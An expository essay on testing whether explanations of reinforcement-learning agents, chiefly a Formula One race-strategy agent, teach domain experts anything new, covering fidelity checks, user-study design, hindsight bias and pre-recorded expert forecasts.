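# Testing whether explanations of learned agents tell domain experts anything new

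## Learned agents, explanations and what experts already know

A learned agent is a computer program that got its rule for choosing actions from data or from trial and error, instead of from a programmer. Researchers have built such agents for traffic lights, power grids, heating systems and board games. The rule is usually stored in a neural network, where nobody can simply read it. The field of explainable reinforcement learning addresses this problem, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 of its papers. An action that an agent proposes without reasons is a recommendation. An explanation adds information about why the agent acts as it does.

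The people who might use these explanations often know the work already. A Formula One strategist does not need a chart to learn that worn tyres bring a pit stop nearer, even if the chart describes the agent accurately. Developers who show that an explanation is accurate therefore still need different evidence to establish whether it adds to what practitioners know.

### How a learned agent chooses

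Most agents in this literature learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by acting and receiving rewards. At each step the agent receives a state, a set of values describing its situation, and picks an action. It then receives a numerical reward and a new state. The rule that links states to actions is its policy, written π(s) = a when the same state always leads to the same action. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, the total reward over the whole task. One common method, Q-learning, estimates a value Q(s, a), the return to expect from taking action a in state s and acting well from then on. After each step the algorithm moves its estimate slightly towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward just received plus the value of the best action in the next state, discounted by γ. The trained agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

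Thomas, Russo and colleagues (2025) describe an agent of this type, which they built with the Mercedes team, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Formula One Race Strategy*. A team cannot alter the car during a race, but it can change the tyres. Soft tyres are the fastest when new but wear out quickly, hard tyres are slower but last longer, and mediums lie in between. Once per lap, the agent chooses whether to stay out or stop for softs, mediums or hards. Its state has 14 inputs, including the share of the race completed, the current tyre and its wear, the gaps to other cars and whether a safety car is out.

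The agent earns a reward of 1 for an ordinary lap. It loses 10 for each stop beyond the first valid one and 1,000 for a failure such as calling for an unavailable tyre. At the finish it receives 100 times the championship points for its position, so a win earns 2,500.

Thomas and colleagues trained the agent in Mercedes' race simulator. In 1,920 simulated runs of the 2023 Bahrain Grand Prix, its average finishing position was 5.33, compared with 5.63 for a set of published fixed strategies and 5.86 for Mercedes' own model. The margin is small, but the car's pace and the simulator's randomness limit how large it could be. A strategist would have some reason to ask whether the agent has learned something useful.

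### What an explanation can consist of

Feature importance gives each input a score for its part in a decision. SHAP, the best-known method, borrows from game theory, where a player's credit depends on how much the result changes when that player leaves the coalition. A surrogate decision tree is a simpler model that copies the agent's behaviour and reaches an action through a series of yes-or-no conditions. Saulières counts 17 works that use surrogate decision trees, more than for any other form of surrogate.

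A counterfactual is a changed version of the state in which the agent would have acted differently. Counterfactuals and importance scores usually explain one decision, whereas a summary of selected behaviour uses a few sequences to give an impression of the whole policy. The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm, for instance, uses the agent's Q-values to find important moments and shows each with the steps before and after it. Reward decomposition splits the reward into parts that mean something to a person, such as finishing position and the penalty for extra stops, to show which part favoured the action. Learned concepts are patterns inside the network that researchers isolate and try to match to ideas a person can grasp, some of which may not have a name yet.

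### Lap 10 in Bahrain

Thomas and colleagues applied feature importance, a surrogate tree and counterfactuals to their agent. Their worked example is the agent's decision not to pit on lap 10 of a simulated 2023 Bahrain race.

In the feature importance chart, lap number had the most influence, and the gap to the car ahead also stood out. The authors took this to mean that the agent was waiting for its pit window, the range of laps in which it expects to stop, and taking account of the car in front. The surrogate tree reached the same action through eleven conditions, several of which overlap. Together they require that the car is not on hard tyres, wear is slowing it by between 0.86 and 2.56 seconds a lap, no more than about 15 laps have gone, the leader is at most 35.55 seconds ahead, the next car is more than 4.56 seconds ahead, the car behind is between 1.80 and 6.39 seconds back, and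 the last lap was at most 1.6% slower than a reference lap. The counterfactual, which concerned a stop for soft tyres, required 4.503 more laps.

Thomas and colleagues report no test with strategists, so we have to infer what a strategist would learn from each statement, using public records as a guide to what the teams already knew.

*Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1* (2026) reports that teams run large numbers of simulations to prepare three or four baseline strategies, which they then adapt during the race. Anyone who arrives with such a plan has already started from lap numbers. The tyre supplier, Pirelli, had also published a forecast for this race the day before. In *2023 Bahrain Grand Prix* (2023), it predicted two stops, with softs first and hards next, because the abrasive track made a one-stop race extremely difficult.

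The gap to the car ahead is just as familiar to strategists. *Virtual Strategy Engineer* (Heilmeier, Thomaser and colleagues, 2020) describes the undercut, in which a driver stuck behind another car stops first, gains time on fresh tyres and gets past while the rival is in the pit lane. Anyone planning an undercut watches that gap. The tree's figure of 4.56 seconds is more likely than the chart to be new to a strategist, who might know the trend without ever having put that number on it. But a single path through a tree does not show what the agent does on the other side of the threshold. At four seconds it might stop, or it might stay out for some other reason.

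Thomas and colleagues point out that the 4.5 laps lead to lap 14, when the eventual winner, Max Verstappen, stopped for soft tyres. The official pit stop summary from the FIA (2023), the sport's governing body, lists 19 drivers. All of them made their first stop between laps 9 and 17, and 16 had stopped by lap 14. The two Mercedes cars came in on laps 12 and 13. The timing of a lap 14 stop would therefore probably have surprised nobody.

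The choice of soft tyres is the most interesting part of the explanation, because it might have told experts something new. Pirelli's post-race report, *2023 Bahrain Grand Prix – Sunday* (2023), records that only Red Bull completed a soft, soft, hard strategy. Formula 1's *Monday Morning Debrief* explains that Ferrari, Aston Martin and Mercedes had considered the idea but judged it slower, because their drivers would have had to give up too much pace to make softs last for two stints. If the agent favoured a second set of softs on lap 14, its choice would have contradicted the judgement of Mercedes's strategists. The counterfactual does not establish that it did, and the soft stop is the part of the explanation with the weakest connection to the agent. Thomas and colleagues picked that stop as a hypothetical and used the surrogate tree to compute what would bring it about. In their own check,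 the tree had matched none of the agent's 58 stops for softs.

### Faithful, understandable, new, true

An explanation can be faithful to the agent, understandable, new to the expert and true of the world. These are separate properties, and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence of another.

Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the agent does. Thomas and colleagues define it in much the same way, but for their counterfactuals they instead measured how many features of the state had to change (1.630 on average). A small change makes the explanation simple, but it doesn't show that the agent would have acted differently. The direct check is to give the agent the altered state and observe what it does.

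Whether an explanation is understandable depends on who is reading it. A printout of every weight in the network would be perfectly faithful, but nobody on the pit wall could use it. Thomas and colleagues judged understandability themselves. They considered bar charts easy to read and thought that trees with a depth of four to six looked comprehensible enough, although the path in their own example has eleven conditions. Four of the nine authors worked for Mercedes, so the group had racing knowledge, but its members already knew how the explanations worked.

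Novelty also depends on the reader, and researchers can easily mistake a lack of it for success. *Explainable Time Series Prediction of Tyre Energy in Formula One Race Strategy* (2025) shows the problem, though it studies a forecasting model rather than an agent. Steering wheel angle ranked as the most important input and whether the car was in the pits ranked second, which makes sense because a stationary car puts no energy through its tyres. The authors call this ranking "along the lines of what we were expecting". That agreement is a fair reason to trust the forecaster somewhat more, since a model that ignored steering would be suspect, but it also suggests that they learned little about tyres from the ranking. They left user studies with strategists to future work.

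Whether an explanation is true of the world depends on both what the agent learned and how accurately the explanation describes it. Another version of the Formula One agent, trained only on the Japanese track, usually started simulated races at Abu Dhabi on mediums and then stopped for softs three times within about four laps, near laps 38, 41 and 42. It finished on average 8.5 places behind Mercedes' model. A faithful explanation of this strategy would be new to any strategist, but it would be very bad advice.

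The reward can also mislead in a less obvious way, because positions 11 to 20 all earn zero points. An agent that can't reach tenth place gains nothing by finishing eleventh instead of last. An explanation might accurately describe its indifference between those positions without revealing anything about racing.

Agreement with the real race is weak evidence that lap 14 was a good time for another car to stop. Verstappen won after stopping on that lap, but Red Bull's car was so much faster than the rest that, in Formula 1's assessment, the team could have won on almost any tyre strategy.

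### Knowing the domain and knowing the agent

An expert can know a trend without knowing whether the agent follows it. Strategists know that a driver loses less time by stopping when a safety car is out, because the other cars slow down on the track while the speed limit in the pit lane stays the same. The agent receives the safety car's status as an input but may not use it well. An explanation showing that the agent ignored safety cars would teach a strategist nothing new about racing, but it would help them judge when to overrule the agent.

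Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) formalize this distinction in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*. In their notation, the function f gives the correct answer in each case, the function g gives the model's answer, and z indicates where the two differ. A person approximates these with fᴴ, their beliefs about the task; gᴴ, their beliefs about the model; and zᴴ, their sense of when the model is wrong. The superscript H stands for the person's intuitions about the task.

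Their main result is that, without assumptions about those intuitions, an explanation can improve gᴴ but not fᴴ or zᴴ, because methods of explanation mostly derive their output from g. In their causal diagram, once the case and the model are fixed, the model's answer carries no further information about the correct one. A person needs some knowledge of the task to get from "this is how the model works" to "this is how the task works", or to "the model is wrong here". Someone who has never watched a race could use the lap 10 chart to get better at predicting the agent, but could not tell whether staying out was wise. A strategist could compare the chart with what they know of tyres and traffic, and might notice the agent giving weight to something irrelevant.

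The framework deals with classification, where every case has a correct label. A pit stop decision has only better or worse prospects, so the result applies to race strategy as an analogy, not a proof. Chen and colleagues also ran experiments with people, which they say support the theorems but don't directly establish them. Participants agreed with the model more often when the researchers had removed their intuitions about the task, and also when the explanation was consistent with the intuitions they had.

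That last result matters particularly for experts, because an explanation that repeats what strategists already believe could make them readier to follow the agent without teaching them anything about racing. Whether it teaches them anything about the agent depends on what they had assumed about it. An explanation is a restatement when the experts already believed its content and already expected it of the agent. For example, any strategist already believes that "lap number matters most". This explanation would be a restatement for a strategist who assumed the agent had learned a pit window, but one who suspected it of reacting only to the car ahead would learn something about the agent.

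## Decide what the explanation should change and how to measure it

Thomas and colleagues hoped their explanations would improve strategists' trust in the agent, but their checks of fidelity and readability could not show whether trust had improved or whether the agent deserved more trust. Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding at the start what the explanation should enable an expert to do that she could not do before.

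Experts commonly want an explanation for one of four reasons. The expert may want assurance that the agent behaves sensibly before she relies on it, so the outcome to measure is whether she accepts sound agents and rejects faulty ones. She may need to predict what the agent will do or where it will go wrong, which researchers can test on cases she has not seen. She may want to make better decisions with the agent's help, which for a race strategist could mean a better average finishing position in a simulator. Or she may hope to learn something about racing itself. In that case, researchers need a transfer test, which gives her new cases without the explanation, and evidence that what she learned is true.

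An explanation can succeed at one of these and fail at the rest. For example, it can help a researcher debug an agent but not help users judge how far to trust it (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025, *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*).

### When confirmation is worth having

An explanation that agrees with what experts already know can still be useful for assurance. An agent that learned by trial and error may have missed something obvious, as the one in the Abu Dhabi races had, so a strategist who finds out that the agent responds sensibly to worn tyres has a better reason to use it.

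The value of the explanation depends on how much she doubted the agent. Suppose she thinks there is a probability p that the agent handles safety cars properly. If it does, she gains B places on average by using it. If it doesn't, she loses L places by using it. If she ignores it, she neither gains nor loses places. Without an explanation, she should use the agent only when pB is greater than (1 − p)L. With an explanation that reliably shows whether the agent is sound, she uses it only when it is, and expects to gain pB. The value of the explanation is the difference between her expected gains with and without it, which is the smaller of pB and (1 − p)L.

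For example, suppose B is 2 places and L is 6. A strategist who puts p at 0.6 would not use the agent without an explanation, so an explanation is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 places to her on average, all from the chance that it confirms the agent is sound. At p = 0.9 she would use the agent anyway, so confirmation would not change what she does. The explanation is then worth 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 places on average, all from the chance that it reveals a fault. At p = 1 she is already certain the agent is sound, so an explanation is worth nothing to her.

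A real strategist has more options than this. For example, she could follow the agent on tyre choice but ignore it when the safety car is out. The calculation also assumes that the explanation would have looked different if the agent had been faulty. A chart that makes every agent look sensible has no value for assurance, however much the expert doubted the agent beforehand.

A study of assurance therefore needs some faulty agents. Researchers can compare how often experts accept the sound agents and the faulty ones. If an explanation raises both rates equally, it has made experts more trusting without making them better at telling the agents apart.

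### Predicting actions and finding faults

Gyevnar and Towers argue that researchers rely too heavily on asking people whether they understood or liked an explanation. They propose measuring what people can do with the explanation, and describe several methods.

The simplest test is to show someone a state and an explanation and ask what the agent will do next. Researchers can also ask which overall goal the agent is pursuing, what it is trying to achieve over its next few actions, or what would have to change for it to act differently. When people and agents work together, researchers can record the team's score or count how often its members get in each other's way. They can time the answers in either setting, although Gyevnar and Towers call this measure very noisy.

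Each measure has weaknesses. Researchers have not agreed on how to define an agent's short-term goals, so they may have to label the goals by hand. A test of next actions is unfair if the explanation includes the action, and a test of what would change the agent's decision is hard to use with counterfactual explanations, which usually contain the answer. A team can also score well without using the explanation.

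Gyevnar and Towers also warn that next actions "could be easy to guess". The Formula One agent is an extreme case. Thomas and colleagues recorded 5,122 of its decisions over 100 simulated races, and 4,780 were to stay out. Someone who knew nothing about racing could be right 93.3% of the time by always predicting "stay out".

An older experiment shows the same problem with people. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues built a simple strategy game in which an agent had to attack one of four areas of a map. They asked 124 people with no training in AI to predict the agent's choice at 14 points in the game. After each prediction, participants saw what the agent did. Depending on their group, they also saw a map of the inputs that influenced its choice, bars showing the rewards it expected, both explanations, or neither.

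At four of the 14 points, at least 75% of the people without explanations predicted correctly, so explanations could do little to improve accuracy. Where the agent did something counter-intuitive, no group did better than guessing. An average over all 14 points would hide the difference between these situations.

The reward bars did help participants notice a flaw that their predictions did not capture. The agent had learned to expect heavy penalties for harming its own side, even when it was attacking an enemy. Eight participants noticed this when describing how the agent worked, and all eight had seen the reward bars. The agent attacked its own side only when it had no other option, so a test of how well people predicted its next action could easily have missed the problem.

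If the purpose is to find faults, it is better to ask about them directly. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, did this with an agent that had learned to make coffee in a simulated kitchen. They moved, blocked or removed an object so that the agent failed, then asked 70 people to work out what had changed. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots of the attempt. The explanation group also saw images of the surroundings the agent had expected.

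Participants chose one of four objects and one of four things that might have happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance (about 6%) of being correct. Those with the explanation were right 64.9% of the time, compared with 26.5% for those without it. The 26.5% is a much better baseline than chance because people could work out some of the faults just by watching.

Singh and colleagues used strange recipes, with ingredients such as lava, so that participants could not rely on common sense. This makes the effect of the explanation easier to isolate, but it also removes the prior knowledge an expert would use. A strategist watching a failed race might diagnose far more than 26.5% of the faults unaided, which would leave the explanation less room to help.

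### A surrogate that misses most of the stops

The same high rate of staying out makes the Formula One surrogate tree look more faithful to the agent than it is. Thomas and colleagues report that the tree copied the agent with an accuracy of 0.926, and describe its fidelity as strong. They also publish a count of how often the tree matched each action. The comparison below, which is not theirs, adds up those counts and applies a rule that always stays out to the same 5,122 decisions.

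| | Surrogate tree | Rule that never stops |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that match the agent | 4,744 (92.6%) | 4,780 (93.3%) |
| Agent's 342 stops matched, with the right tyre | 45 (13.2%) | 0 |
| Agent's 342 stops matched, with any tyre | 52 (15.2%) | 0 |
| Stops predicted when the agent stayed out | 81 | 0 |

The tree agrees with the agent slightly less often than a rule that never predicts a stop. The tree is still more informative, because it correctly predicts some of the agent's stops. But it misses about 85% of them, and the agent stops in only 52 of the 133 cases where the tree predicts a stop.

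Thomas and colleagues also give the tree an F1 score of 0.910, which combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of real cases that the model finds. They take the score as a sign that the model does well on every type of action, although the tree never matched a stop for soft tyres. Weighting each action by how common it is reproduces their figure from the counts, so staying out accounts for nearly all of the score. The rule that never stops scores 0.901 on the same measure. If all four actions count equally, the tree's score falls to 0.34 and the rule's to 0.24.

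For a strategist, the stops are the decisions that matter. To find out whether the tree can explain them, a researcher should report its fidelity on stops separately before taking up any experts' time.

### Identifying the agent's goal

Asking about an agent's goal avoids some of these problems, because the answer depends on more than the agent's most common action. Towers, Du and colleagues tried this with Ms. Pacman in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025). They trained four agents on different rewards. One learned to eat dots, one to eat energy pills and the ghosts they make vulnerable, one to survive, and one to lose a life as quickly as possible.

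The researchers recruited 100 people online and showed each of them four types of explanation, with four questions for each type. For each question, participants saw a moment from the game and an explanation of the agent's decision, and had to identify which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

Participants were right 53.0% of the time when the explanation was a video of the agent in a similar situation during training. They were right 34.9% of the time with a forecast of the agent's rewards over its next 40 steps, 28.7% with a sentence describing its next action, and 22.5% with an image highlighting the most influential parts of the screen.

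Some of the correct answers had little to do with understanding. With the reward forecasts, people did much better on the agent whose goal was to lose a life (50.5%) than on the others, probably because only that agent had negative rewards and they could identify it by the minus sign. With the next-action sentences, they did best on the agent whose goal was to survive (46.5%), but they also chose "survive" in 144 of all 400 answers, though it was correct for only 100. Someone who chose it that often regardless of the explanation would be right on 36% of the survival questions. Towers and colleagues suspect that people preferred to believe the agent was trying to stay alive. Experts' expectations could inflate their scores in the same way whenever an agent behaves as they assume it will.

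Participants' own ratings were a poor guide to their accuracy. On a five-point scale, they rated their understanding at 3.56 with the videos and 3.50 with the next-action sentences, although their accuracy differed by 24 percentage points between the two. When they felt very confident about an answer based on a next-action sentence, they were right only 20.8% of the time, though this covers just 48 answers. Confidence did rise with accuracy for the videos, so it can be informative, but researchers can't tell when it is without also measuring accuracy.

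Towers and colleagues acknowledge that they asked only four questions per explanation, that some participants found the instructions confusing, and that they did not check whether people were still paying attention later in the survey. They also had no group without explanations. The next-action sentences can partly serve as a substitute, since Gyevnar and Towers suggest a plain description of the next action as one possible baseline. Compared with those sentences, people scored much higher with the videos, about six points higher with the reward forecasts, and slightly lower with the highlighted images. The questions were only about the agent, so these results don't show what an expert would learn about playing the game.

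### Approval and trust

Researchers often have access to only a few experts, and it is easier to ask for their opinions than to test them. In an early example, *Why? Why not? When?*, Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021) demonstrated PolicyExplainer, an interactive tool for questioning an agent about its decisions, to three researchers who worked on HIV and vaccines. The agent recommended drugs for simulated patients, choosing either of two types, both together or neither. Over several weeks the experts exchanged emails with the developers, joined video calls and directed an operator who explored the tool for them.

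The experts liked it and found it easy to use. Two said its question-and-answer format helped them think through alternatives. One looked at a chart of the agent's recommendations and said the agent seemed to have learned to give the same drugs to similar patients. Mishra and colleagues concluded that the explanations increased trust, including among domain experts.

The tree behind the explanations matched the agent in at least 99% of cases, so fidelity was not the weak point. But Mishra and colleagues report no test of whether the experts could predict what the agent would do, spot a bad recommendation or choose better treatments. Even the evidence on trust is thin, because the ratings came from ten computer science students in a separate study. The experts gave comments instead.

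The remark about similar patients could have been valuable assurance if the expert had suspected the agent of prescribing erratically, since the chart gave a reason to reconsider. But the same remark could have come from an expert who had assumed from the start that any competent agent would treat similar patients alike, and was only restating that belief.

Trust can also rise when an explanation contains no information. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019), 30 people planned meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. A mock-up of a nutrition app recommended salad for lunch anyway. Ten participants saw no explanations, ten saw realistic ones that included how certain the app was, and ten saw empty ones, such as a statement that the app needed their details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

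Four of the ten people given empty explanations chose the salad, as did four of the ten given realistic ones and none of the ten given no explanation. Both groups that received explanations also tended to rate the app as more trustworthy than the group without them, although the realistic explanations did better on a direct question about trusting the algorithm. With ten people in each group, these results are only suggestive. Eiband and colleagues recommend comparing real explanations with empty ones, because otherwise researchers can't tell whether an effect comes from an explanation's content or its mere presence.

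Empty or misleading explanations don't always persuade people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether Eurovision songs were winners or losers. Those who saw bogus explanations followed the AI less often. The effect probably depends on the task and the explanation's appearance, which is a reason to include the comparison instead of assuming the result.

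In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made less sense to them. Experts might therefore give the best ratings to explanations that match their existing reasoning, and mark down an agent that has found something unfamiliar but useful. Usefulness ratings can also mislead, since doctors' ratings of explanations have not matched how much the explanations influenced them.

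Ratings are still useful because experts probably won't read an explanation they find tiresome. Gyevnar and Towers recommend collecting opinions alongside objective measures for this reason. But ratings help predict whether people will adopt a tool, and a study that relies on them alone can't establish that anyone learned anything.

### Prediction is not a substitute for decisions

If the purpose is to improve decisions, even an objective test of prediction may mislead. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared tests of prediction and decision-making using photographs of food. A simulated AI judged whether the fat content of each plate was above a certain percentage, and it was wrong a quarter of the time.

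In one experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content of plates of food and an explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. In another, people saw the AI's recommendation and explanation and judged the plates for themselves. Both experiments used two types of explanation. One showed four plates that the AI treated as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

People who predicted the AI's output trusted and preferred the similar plates, while people who made their own decisions trusted and preferred the ingredient lists. But the decision-makers recognised the AI's errors better when shown the similar plates. A developer who chose an explanation by asking them which they preferred would have picked the one that was less helpful for recognising errors.

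Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the tasks differ because a prediction task forces people to study the explanation. Someone who is making a decision can skim or ignore it, and has good reason to when time is short. A strategist might predict the agent perfectly when she has time to study its explanations, but still make the same calls as before when she has one lap to decide on a stop during a race.

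The participants were members of the public, and judging food from photographs is very different from race strategy, so their preferences may not carry over to experts. The design is more useful to copy, because it included one group that decided without the AI and another that saw its recommendations without explanations. Comparing these groups lets researchers separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the explanations.

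Each of the four purposes has at least one cheap way to get a respectable result without learning anything from the explanation:

| Purpose | Outcome to measure | Trivial baseline to beat |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance that the agent behaves sensibly | How much more often experts accept sound agents than faulty ones | Accepting every agent; acceptance after an empty explanation |
| Prediction of actions or faults | Correct predictions on new cases, with rare but important actions scored separately; correct diagnosis of planted faults | Always predicting the commonest action; diagnosing faults by watching the agent |
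| Better decisions | Quality of the expert's final decisions | The expert alone; the expert with the recommendation but no reasons; always following the agent |
| New domain knowledge | Correct answers in a transfer test, on points that independent evidence supports | The answers the expert gave before seeing the explanation |

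## Record what experts believe before they see the explanation

If Mishra and colleagues had asked their medical experts afterwards whether the explanations told them anything new, the answers would have been unreliable. Once people know a result, they tend to overestimate how well they would have predicted it, an error psychologists call hindsight bias. An expert could therefore sincerely report that a useful explanation contained nothing new.

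### What people think they would have known

The classic experiments are Fischhoff's from 1975, later reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Students read a description of about 150 words of an event they were unlikely to know, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. They then gave a probability to each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the description. Four other groups also read a final sentence stating the outcome, which was different for each group, so three of the four stated outcomes were false.

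Fischhoff found that students who were told how an event ended judged that ending more likely than students who weren't told. In a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas, students who weren't told the ending put the probability of a British victory at 33.8%, while those told that the British had won put it at 57.2%. The probability given to a Gurkha victory, which never happened, was 21.3% among students who weren't told an ending and 38.4% among those told that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. In all of them, students gave the ending a higher probability when they were told it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

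The students also changed their minds about which facts had mattered. Those who read about a British victory gave more weight to a line about officers who "learned caution only after sharp reverses". An explanation of an agent could have the same effect. A strategist who has just read that the gap to the car ahead drove a decision may feel that it was always the obvious thing to watch.

Fischhoff then gave 80 students an ending and asked them to answer as they would have without it. They still rated the reported ending 9.2 points higher than people who hadn't seen an ending. When another 94 students guessed how uninformed students had answered, knowing the ending raised their guesses by 8.7 points. Developers are in a similar position when they decide what experts must already know, because they have seen the agent's behaviour and can't easily imagine not having seen it.

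People also misremember forecasts they actually made. In a study by Fischhoff and Beyth, people estimated the chances of various events on the eve of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Between two weeks and six months later, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that hadn't.

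Later attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) successfully repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) repeated it with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, although pooling all the comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. Pinto (2024) reports the other failure in almost the same words as the Brazilian study, so the two may not be independent. According to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, Chen and colleagues also successfully repeated a related 1977 experiment with 608 people and found an effect of 0.40.

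People can sometimes correct for what they know. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who judged an outcome in hindsight gave it an average probability of 58.85%, then lowered this to 49.22% when asked for a foresight judgement. The correction was about the right size for the group, but a researcher can't infer from it whether a particular strategist had expected a particular claim.

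Asking experts afterwards how surprised they feel isn't a reliable substitute for recording their beliefs beforehand either. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people rated outcomes as less foreseeable after learning them than before, yet their memories of what they had expected moved towards what had happened. So someone can feel surprised and still misremember their forecast.

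The size of hindsight bias is therefore uncertain and probably varies with the task. But recording experts' beliefs in advance takes little time and removes the problem whether the bias is large or small.

### Forecasts as a baseline

Social scientists face the same difficulty when critics dismiss their findings as obvious. *Predict science to improve science* (DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt, 2019) proposes collecting forecasts from experts before anyone knows a study's results. Researchers could then compare a result with the average forecast as well as with zero, so even a null result could be interesting if experts had predicted a large effect.

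The three economists built an online platform for this purpose, described in Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms*. Researchers post a prediction survey that takes 5 to 15 minutes, and can look at the forecasts before running the study or wait until the results are in. Looking early is useful for testing explanations of agents. If every strategist already thinks a claim is 95% likely to be true, the developers can drop it before anyone spends time on a trial.

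When a result differs from what experts forecast, the study might be flawed, as Vivalt points out in The Conversation's *Predicting research results can mean better science and better advice*. If the study is sound and others can repeat it, the experts may need to change their minds.

Experts are not always good forecasters, even in their own field. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked 208 academic experts to forecast how 15 treatments would affect people's effort on a task. The average forecast was quite accurate, but academic rank, citations and field made no difference to individual accuracy. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) drew the conclusion in its title from five studies of this kind.

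DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) report similar results in *Forecasting Social Science*, which analyses the largest collection, 53,298 forecasts for 100 projects on the platform. On average, forecasters overestimated treatment effects. Those with expertise in a field were no more accurate about it than others, and more confident forecasters tended to be less accurate.

Strategists may do better than these forecasters, who predicted the results of experiments, mostly without the quick feedback that a strategist gets every race weekend. But a recorded belief is only evidence of what an expert thinks, so if an explanation contradicts a strategist who was 90% sure, either the explanation or the strategist could be wrong.

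### Turning an explanation into questions

To use forecasts with a learned agent, researchers first need to turn its explanation into checkable claims. "Lap number matters most" is too vague, because no observation would show whether it is true. A claim should describe a situation and what happens in it.

Each claim also needs two versions, one about racing and one about the agent. The examples below adapt the lap 10 explanation from Thomas and colleagues' Formula One agent. The last row is a plausible false claim like those a researcher would add.

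| Source of the claim | Version about racing | Version about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Stopping for softs on lap 14 gives a better average finish than staying out | The agent would stop for softs on lap 14 |
| Surrogate tree | With the car ahead only 4 seconds away on lap 10, stopping at once gives a better average finish than staying out | With that gap, the agent would stop on lap 10 |
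| Invented | When wear costs 2 seconds a lap on lap 10, stopping at once gives a better average finish than staying out | With that wear, the agent would stop on lap 10 |

Researchers should find the correct answers about the agent by putting it in each situation and recording its action. The surrogate tree can't supply them, since it misses most of the agent's stops. The invented claim needs the same check, because it might happen to be true. If the agent doesn't stop for softs on lap 14, the explanation is unfaithful and the developers should fix it before recruiting anyone.

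The answers about racing are harder to get. The researcher can compare the two choices over many runs in a simulator, but the agent also learned in a simulator and may have learned its errors. If there is no independent evidence, the researcher can still record how much the explanation differs from the expert's belief, without marking the expert right or wrong.

The session itself can run like this:

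1. Tell every expert the same basic facts about the agent, including its inputs, its rewards and how it trained, but nothing about its behaviour.
2. Ask an open question, such as what they would expect to make it stop.
3. Have them make their own decisions in a set of race situations.
4. Show the claims in random order, true and false together, and ask for two probabilities per claim: that it holds in racing, and that it holds for the agent.
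5. Save the answers with a time stamp, then show the explanation and reveal the answers.
6. Ask for the probabilities again.

The experts should give all their probabilities before any of them sees an answer. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur, 2023) reports an experiment in which people's memories of their earlier judgements shifted even when they learned facts about other items in the same domain. A strategist who learns that the agent tends to choose soft tyres at Bahrain will probably judge the claims about other tracks differently too.

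The two probabilities together show whether an explanation only restates what the expert already believed. Suppose a race strategist is 99% sure that a pit stop loses less time under a safety car. An explanation showing that the agent takes advantage of this is a restatement if she was also 99% sure that the agent did this, but not if she was 60% sure.

### Questions that give the answer away

Experts can sometimes tell from the wording of a questionnaire which claims are true. A claim that mentions 4.56 seconds looks as though it came from a computer, while one that mentions "a small gap" looks as though a researcher made it up. True and false claims should therefore be equally specific. One way to achieve this is to offer several versions of the same claim, with gaps of 2.5, 4.5 and 6.5 seconds.

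False claims also need to be plausible to someone who knows the subject, or the expert can pick out the true ones by elimination. Somebody with racing experience should write them. Before the strategists see the list, the researcher can try all of it on people who know nothing about racing. If these people separate true from false much better than chance, either the wording gives away the answers or the claims are common sense.

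Reading a claim can also suggest a new idea. A strategist who had never considered softs for the second stint might give the idea 40% after reading it, which would make it look as if she had half believed it already. The open question and the decisions therefore come before the list. If nobody mentions a second set of softs unprompted and nobody chooses it, the 40% is weaker evidence that she already held the idea.

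### Knowledge that shows in decisions

Experts reveal some of what they know only when they act. A strategist might give a low probability to the claim that 4.56 seconds is an important gap because she has never thought of it as a number. But if she sees pairs of situations that differ only in the gap ahead, and she consistently stops at 4 seconds and stays out at 5, she already uses something close to the tree's threshold. The explanation would give her words for it, which might help her train a junior colleague, but it would be unlikely to change her own decisions.

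An expert may also state a rule firmly and then break it whenever traffic is heavy, without noticing. If the baseline recorded only her stated beliefs, it would include knowledge she doesn't use, and an explanation that got her to apply her own rule would look like a restatement of what she already knew.

Pairs of situations are slow to prepare, so researchers can keep them for the claims that matter most. Researchers should present the decisions in the simulator or display the expert normally uses, since a strategist who usually sees live timing may not recognise a situation from a row of numbers.

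### Measuring surprise

An expert's surprise at the correct answer is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability she recorded for that answer beforehand. For a claim she gave a probability of 0.9, her surprise is 0.15 bits if the claim turns out to be true and 3.3 bits if it turns out to be false. A probability of 0.5 gives 1 bit either way, as with a fair coin toss.

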